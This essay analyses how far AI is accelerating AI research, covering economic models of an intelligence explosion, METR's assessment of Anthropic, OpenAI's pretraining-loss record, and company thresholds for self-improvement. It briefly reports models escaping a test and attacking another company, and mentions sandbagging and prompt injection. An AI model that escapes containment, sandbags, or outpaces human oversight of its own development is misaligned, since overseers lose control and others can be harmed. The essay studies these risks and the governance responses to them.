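Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Forethought argues that an algorithm that needs half as much computation doubles both the number of AI researchers a company can run and the number of experiments it can do at a given level of capability. If small experiments are enough, labour and compute therefore grow together. Research effort F in Whitfill and Wu's equation then rises in proportion to A, even if the two inputs are perfect complements, and the condition for an explosion is again φ + λ > 1.

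If experiments have to be close to the size of the largest models, this argument fails, because better algorithms normally go into better models and each experiment still needs the same share of the chips. Forethought replies that frontier-size experiments have become scarcer for a decade, since the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, but algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is the best evidence against a hard limit, but it isn't decisive, because computing for smaller experiments grew enormously over the same years and would not grow that way in a software intelligence explosion. If algorithmic progress has also depended on ever larger training runs, as work by Gundlach and others suggests, the past decade is an even poorer guide to what would happen with a fixed supply of chips.

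Forethought also points out that factory studies measure the effect of adding workers, while automated researchers might be smarter and faster as well. Eight AI researchers in one survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. Forethought settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year on the same hardware.

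Ho and Whitfill are less optimistic about the feedback. They define the return to research, *r*, so that doubling the inputs multiplies software efficiency by 2^*r*. With fully automated research and no compute limit, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. From OpenAI's growth since late 2022 they take rates of 1.1 a year for efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff (in natural logarithms), and they give compute a weight of two thirds because it accounts for about that share of spending. This gives

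*r* = 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

If research follows the Cobb–Douglas form and only labour can grow, *r* must be multiplied by labour's exponent of one third, which leaves about 0.3. This correction also lowers Ho and Whitfill's other estimates, based on counts of published papers, from above 1 to below it. However, it assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the computing that experiments need, which Forethought disputes.

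### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues put the various limits into one framework. Better algorithms affect the search for the next ones directly, by making them easier or harder to find, and also indirectly, by making models more capable of research. If ε(*x*, *y*) is the percentage by which *x* rises when *y* rises by 1%, A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ its rate of improvement and C the capability of the models, progress accelerates by itself when

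ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

To compare this with data, they assume that people, AI researchers and experiment compute combine into a single quantity, research effort R. As long as the direct effect is below 1, the condition then becomes

return to research × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

They put the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The third is about 6.5 when capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. They estimate it at 9%, based on Anthropic engineers' reports that Claude made them four times as productive after a gain of 16 points. Spread evenly over those points, a fourfold increase is about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09.

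But research effort depends on experiments as well as engineers' productivity. If labour has an exponent of one third, making it four times as productive speeds up research by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3% per point. If labour and experiments are strict complements and experiments are already the scarce input, the gain is zero.

Each bottleneck lowers a particular factor in the product. If AI lacks the judgement to choose good research questions, people have to keep choosing them, and ε(R, C) falls as other work becomes more plentiful. Shortages of experiment compute and inference compute, the chips that run the AI researchers, lower the same factor, and both come out of the same budget. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Shortages of training compute or data mainly affect ε(C, A),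 because a model may be unable to make full use of a better algorithm without enough of both.

Progress can pass the threshold and later fall back below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost by just under half, and further improvements to it hardly matter.

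Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that an explosion could fail to happen even without an experiment bottleneck. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that each chip produces on those tasks. Efficiency gains alone would leave an AI company waiting for people to do the remaining tasks, and capability gains alone would spread the same chips over more tasks, so an explosion requires the return on each to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The main uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. He leaves out possible shortages of compute for experiments and training, which would presumably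 make an explosion less likely.

All these calculations hold the number of chips fixed. But the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If compute strictly limited research, the pace of research would therefore depend on a supply of chips that is growing quickly. This growth also makes it harder to measure how much AI itself contributes, though Salvaggio reports that METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI assistance.

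In a research note for METR, two of the economists call their estimates a loose first draft. They say the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Data that nobody has collected

A model can only learn a skill from examples or from practice with feedback, and for some research skills neither is readily available. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, makes this case in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer. AI researchers learn many skills on the job, such as choosing promising experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and even a model that learns more from each example would still need examples of it.

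Companies could record experts at work. Reed expects this to take months and the first attempt to fail, after which engineers would need more time to learn how to use the recordings. He thinks these delays could lengthen an AI takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, says a lack of experts already limits his work. To train models to resist prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an AI), his company needs people who are very good at such attacks, and few are available to hire.

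The article also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's comparison of AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades to develop because safety and practical problems limit how quickly each version can learn from the last. The comparison applies better to physical work than to AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes computing time but hurts nobody.

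Forethought's September 2026 article on data starts from this difference. An AI company that wants to automate its own research owns the workplace, employs the experts and can see exactly where its models fail. It can write tests for the missing skills and have AI systems spend a long time preparing good demonstrations. It also doesn't need ever more data, because researchers can reuse the same data across experiments and software progress includes learning the same things from less data.

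Forethought's most persuasive argument is that a learning method discovered in one field can work in others. AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer, the network design behind language models, was developed for text and later worked for images and sound. An AI that found a much better learning method inside a data centre could apply it to other kinds of work, perhaps with no more examples than a person needs.

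Forethought accepts some delays, including one it calls the "paradigm tax". Current models learned today's methods from millions of posts, tutorials and programs written by people. If an AI invented a replacement for the transformer, no such material would exist, and the next model would learn very little from a few papers by the inventor. The AI might be as good as people at the methods it inherited but worse at using its own inventions until it had written many varied examples or could learn from fewer. Forethought would still be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion.

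That estimate is reasonable for material that AI can write and check by itself, because faster AI produces it faster. Feedback from outside does not speed up in the same way. A model that has to learn which research directions succeed may need to wait for projects to finish. If some projects always take months, each generation faces a fixed delay, as it would with a fixed training time. This is the most serious problem for Forethought's view, though how much it matters depends on how many research skills a model can learn from experiments that last hours or days.

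A shortage of data may matter most before an intelligence explosion begins. Forethought concedes that it might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because reinforcement learning still generalises poorly and there are few records of good research judgement. It also accepts that much of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress may come from better data, which would make their forecasts, including its own, too aggressive.

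The two sides disagree more about what happens afterwards. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from, and it expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion. Firms might refuse to share records that give them an advantage, though Forethought thinks competition and high prices would persuade most of them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every field. Even if he is right, AI could rapidly get better at its own research while a lack of data delayed its progress in other jobs. In the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, the self-improvement feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms.

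## How much AI has sped up AI development so far

During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed measurements of how much AI has sped up AI research. These measurements cover different things, which people often confuse. An engineer who merges eight times as much code is probably not eight times as useful, and a company whose researchers are four times as productive does not progress four times as fast, because testing their ideas still takes chips. Labour uplift, which lies between code output and overall progress, is the number of times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match their output with it.

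### Code, speed tests and surveys

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presumably would not have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so it did not gain four years of progress.

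Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

A 52-fold speedup almost certainly wouldn't carry over to a frontier model, where it would cut a 100-day training run to about two days. The test's starting code must have been very inefficient to allow such a gain, whereas engineers have already spent years tuning the code for the largest runs. The test also has a fixed goal and a score that the model can check in moments, which suits AI better than most research does.

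Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had made a poor choice, showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence about judgement than the comparison with researchers. Anthropic deliberately picked such moments, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers.

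In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In April, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold uplift would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if all its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. He considered that very unlikely.

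There are other reasons to distrust such polls. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited the June figures and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public, when the company had a reason to look impressive.

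METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a randomised experiment, which doesn't rely on people's guesses. Participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI. But it suggests a newer model can still make a large difference to people who already have a good one.

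### METR inside Anthropic

The most thorough evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

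METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only tasks with a clear right answer. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's previous public estimate was about 1.7 and that newer, unreleased models raised it.

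The confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration and mean that 1.9 is too high. It also suggests that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would mean that 1.4 is too low. Anthropic's models are also getting close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

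A second indicator gave a similar result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, but that Anthropic thought its own estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that other factors unrelated to AI probably helped to start it in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though some researchers reported "signs of life".

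Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can dispute the 1.9 because the index scores are public, but they cannot check the 80% because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it.

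METR disclosed some of the limits on that trust. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

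### Other explanations for the steeper line

Two pseudonymous commenters on the forum LessWrong looked for explanations that give AI less credit. nostalgebraist (2024) added one to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, after METR's assessment appeared. The best score on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar factor and took the lead. Each company's progress has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have got its gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

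This explanation is quite plausible. Nobody credits the 2024 speed-up to AI agents, which were too weak at the time, but the industry's faster pace lasted. Evidently, a company can sustain faster progress for a year or so without AI doing much of the research. METR agrees that AI alone did not start Anthropic's acceleration, so the disagreement is about what has sustained it, and the redactions do the most harm on that question.

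dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways. The steeper line rises by about 29 points a year, compared with roughly 15 before. But the scores also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic moved to its larger Mythos models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one. METR had already argued against a jump alone, and this version keeps a real acceleration, only a smaller one.

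Describing that jump in a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the identifiable gains in Mythos Preview to human research. It had interviewed the people responsible, who said they had made their advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. This doesn't contradict METR, whose 80% refers to the acceleration in October 2026, not the whole year, but it does make one of the largest steps in the chart poor evidence of AI improving AI.

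### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a three-step calculation to work out how much. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence.)

The first separates algorithms from chips. Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the acceleration must come from algorithms. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds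 of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

The second step is to convert the speed-up in algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in labour. Cotra assumes the Cobb–Douglas form, with labour and experiment compute equally important. Progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so speeding it up by a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

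The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If research effort had to double every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, it has to double every six months to keep them improving twice as fast. Growth in staff and chips supplies only one of the two doublings needed each year, so AI has to supply the other, and the uplift from AI must keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed after several months is about 10.

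Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Having ten times as many employees would help less, because they would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from their internal models, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match with the calculated uplift. But the match is weaker than it looks, because the calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. The table below shows the first two steps of the calculation for the range of speed-ups that METR considers possible and for its 1.4 estimate. The figures assume that algorithms and chips used to contribute equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

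| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift (exponent ½) | Labour uplift (exponent ⅓) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 125 |

Ho and Whitfill took a labour exponent of one third from OpenAI's spending. With that exponent, a doubling would imply an uplift of 27, far above what the staff have reported. Either labour matters more than the exponent implies, or something other than labour has contributed.

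Cotra then asks what happens if the speed-up compounds, with better models speeding up the researchers who build still better models. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The arithmetic may be fine, but METR found only one change of pace, which isn't enough to establish that the pace will keep changing.

### How much of the credit belongs to chips

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that experiment compute stayed on its old path. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so each extra chip becomes more valuable and the company has a reason to buy more. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt,

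software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If AI multiplies labour by *u*, the value of an extra unit of compute stays above its old level until compute has also grown by a factor of *u*. Progress then speeds up by *u*^0.55 × *u*^0.45 = *u*, with 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) due to labour and 45% to compute. Splitting METR's 80% in these proportions attributes 44% to AI and 36% to experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but that does not rule out more compute for experiments.

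The objection also lowers Cotra's estimate. If compute grew in step with labour, making algorithms improve three times as fast would take an uplift of 3 instead of 9, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, lists the assumptions behind the result. The main one is that Anthropic could get more compute without paying a steeply higher price for each extra unit. That is probably false, since the company has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. But for AI's share to reach 80%, the price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. Tadepalli also assumes that Anthropic moved its chips around quickly. For AI's share to reach 80% because of slow adjustment, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after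 a year, which he finds hard to believe of a company that presumably thinks about compute all the time. One employee told METR that researchers were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which fits Tadepalli's view that Anthropic had good reason to buy more.

If algorithms are improving three times as fast as before and Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's experiment compute would have to be about three times what the old trend would have supplied. For AI to deserve 80% of the credit for the same speedup, with compute accounting for the rest, experiment compute could be no more than about 1.6 times the old trend. Both figures are possible given how fast Anthropic's spending on computing has grown, and the published evidence doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

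The dispute is also partly about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made them more useful, one could fairly credit AI with the results. But Tadepalli's way of counting is the right one for a software intelligence explosion, because a company with a fixed stock of chips could not respond to better AI researchers by buying more chips. Less than half of the recent acceleration would carry over to that case.

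### OpenAI's pretraining record

The benchmarks in these indexes measure finished models, after reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives a record of pretraining alone and proposes that AI companies use it as a common measure when they set limits on how fast to advance.

The measure is the model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *n* tokens

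loss = −(1/*n*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

and perplexity is *e* raised to this power. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. OpenAI tested 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each doubling of training compute normally reduces the loss by less than the one before.

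The sevenfold speedup in loss improvement overstates how much faster OpenAI's models are improving, because the slow first trend line leaves out most of the progress of those years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although OpenAI's models improved enormously over that time through reasoning and other post-training. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

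The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI admits that it had little unseen code, and Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. If the newer models use longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and an uncorrected comparison would hide some of the earlier progress. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole pattern is an artefact, and a change of tokens in 2024 could hardly explain a break in 2026.

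The loss record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI. Another LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that ordinary human research could explain it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated ideas and then used chips it had been unable to exploit, the loss would drop sharply without much help from AI. SemiAnalysis's account of OpenAI building one model after another on GPT-4o supports this explanation. Human research explains the break at least as well as AI assistance does, though both could easily have contributed.

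On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. The next day, METR researchers suggested why OpenAI's loss broke its trend when broader capability indexes did not. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article. A model with a better base may gain less from thinking at length and so lose part of its advantage in the finished product.

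### Faster progress with retraining

METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while the company was still training new models in the usual way. At OpenAI, the improvement in loss must have come from new pretraining, because post-training does not affect this measure. So the need for long training runs did not prevent a considerable acceleration. If the need to retrain each generation does stop language models from speeding up their own development, these results must be due to human research, more chips or faulty measurement.

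The results are a much weaker test of the claim that retraining limits how fast models can improve themselves, because even at twice the old pace, a company can still fit a three-month training run between frontier models. Similarly, in Burtsev's model, a half-year delay makes little difference at ordinary research speed but a great deal at ten times that speed.

However, the limit may be close. gw infers from the dates of OpenAI's models that five or six months separated Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months. If both figures are right and the runs followed one another, training already takes up more than half of the cycle, so eliminating every other delay would less than double the pace of OpenAI's releases. To speed up further, the company would have to shorten its runs, overlap them or get more improvement out of each, which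 is what Forethought expects companies to do.

It is also unclear whether the acceleration can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require AI research to become about 15% more productive with each extra point on the capabilities index. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in March and about 12 by the autumn. If the index rose at a rate of 29 points a year, it gained about 17 points in those seven months, so the threefold rise in uplift works out to about 7% per point. Both uplift figures are self-reports, and the later one is informal, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Taken at face value, it implies that AI has made Anthropic much faster, but that the company still needs more chips and people to keep accelerating.

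### How forecasters moved

Few forecasters had expected a doubling this soon. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier essay, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast at the leading companies but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. In April, Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe in a fourfold labour uplift. Cotra's calculation implies an uplift at least that large.

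Cotra calls METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra says a naive reading of it implies much shorter timelines than most outside researchers have projected, including the team behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. Mowshowitz estimates that actual progress is several months ahead of that scenario. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year.

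Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly, because he had already expected something like this. He notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Forecasters who had discounted the companies' statements had more reason to change theirs, since an outside evaluator had now looked at the private data and broadly agreed with the companies. But their new dates mostly assume that the acceleration will continue, and neither METR's figure of 1.9 nor OpenAI's loss record covers enough time to establish that.

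## What company safety rules require when AI speeds up AI research

AI companies are in a good position to slow self-improvement. An AI system that designs a better successor can't train it without chips the company owns or rents, and people decide which large training runs get those chips. A frontier run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take months, so managers have many chances to refuse it or cut it short. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also acknowledged the danger of self-improvement in their published safety policies. Each policy sets at least one capability threshold for AI research, a level of ability at which the company promises added safeguards or, in some cases, a halt.

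Companies have some reason to keep these promises. A company that breaks its own published rule has to explain itself to staff, customers and investors. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. But the companies write the frameworks themselves, so a company that promises only to keep better records when its models cross a threshold can meet that commitment by doing just that.

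### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second and current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would accept either of two signs of this:

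- an AI agent that is a "superhuman" research scientist;
- a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (about four weeks), kept up for several months.

The "High" threshold is fairly easy to reach. It corresponds to giving each researcher one good assistant, which might double the labour behind a project, and Anthropic's research staff were already reporting a fourfold uplift in March 2026.

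The Critical threshold is much harder to reach, and its second sign depends on how long training takes. A three-month pretraining run does not fit in a four-week generation, so OpenAI would have to get its improvements from post-training or drastically shorten its pretraining runs. Its example of progress from o1 to o3 suggests post-training, since OpenAI reportedly built both on the same base model. At four weeks each, at least three generations would pass before the pace had lasted "several months", so a company that waited for this sign would recognise the acceleration long after it began. The first sign could come earlier, but it is vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the framework, points out that AI already outperforms people at some narrow tasks, and that OpenAI does not specify what more a superhuman research scientist would have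 to do.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and a committee of the board can review it. Outsiders have had little part in judging self-improvement. According to the same critique, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), but none for self-improvement.

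At the High level, OpenAI promises not to release a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For self-improvement, this specifically requires security that protects the model from theft. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. This is the clearest commitment to stop in any of the three policies, but it is weakened because OpenAI decides what is adequate and can end the halt by writing a standard and judging that it has met it. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards, though it promises to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

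The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, had a simpler rule. The company could continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower.

Cybersecurity is a precedent for how the Critical level works in practice. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked another company, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. It later announced that, based on tests and expert assessments, it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its next model, which is a cautious standard of proof. GPT-6 Astra then became the first model that OpenAI (2026) rated Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it more widely than any earlier model of similar ability.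 A Critical rating can therefore lead to a release with more safeguards, though a model that automates AI research might be harder to make safe than one that finds software flaws.

In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. This rating was below Critical, so it required stronger security but no pause in development. OpenAI released the model that month.

### Google DeepMind's levels

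The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the lower level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the higher level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Google DeepMind does not define "substantially", so it has a lot of freedom in deciding when a model has reached the lower level.

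Google DeepMind tests its models for early signs that they are approaching a threshold, and internal governance bodies review the response. More capable models require better protection against theft. The company also promises to prepare a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached a threshold. If the threshold concerns advanced AI research abilities, it promises to do the same before large-scale use inside the company. This is useful because a model can speed up research for months before any customer sees it. If the internal bodies rejected a safety case, researchers could not use the model widely and the feedback would slow down. But the framework does not require the company to stop training better models, and Google DeepMind warns that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

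### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives the most precise definition. Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three parts:

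1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. AI's automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

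Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 9², or 81-fold. The general formula is

growth in a year = *m*ˢ,

where *m* is normal yearly growth and *s* is the speed-up. With *s* = 1.97, METR's calculation from Anthropic's private figures, growth is about 76-fold. No measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to distinguish that from 81-fold, so whether the threshold has been crossed is partly a matter of judgement.

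Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July change covers cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down. Suppose progress would have fallen to 40% of its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it at 100%. Progress is then two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI, but the threshold is not met because overall progress isn't accelerating. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this has been hard to define.

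The change makes sense for forecasting an explosion, but less for deciding when to increase oversight. In that example, AI systems would be doing much of the company's research, and people could lose track of what the systems were doing even if progress never sped up.

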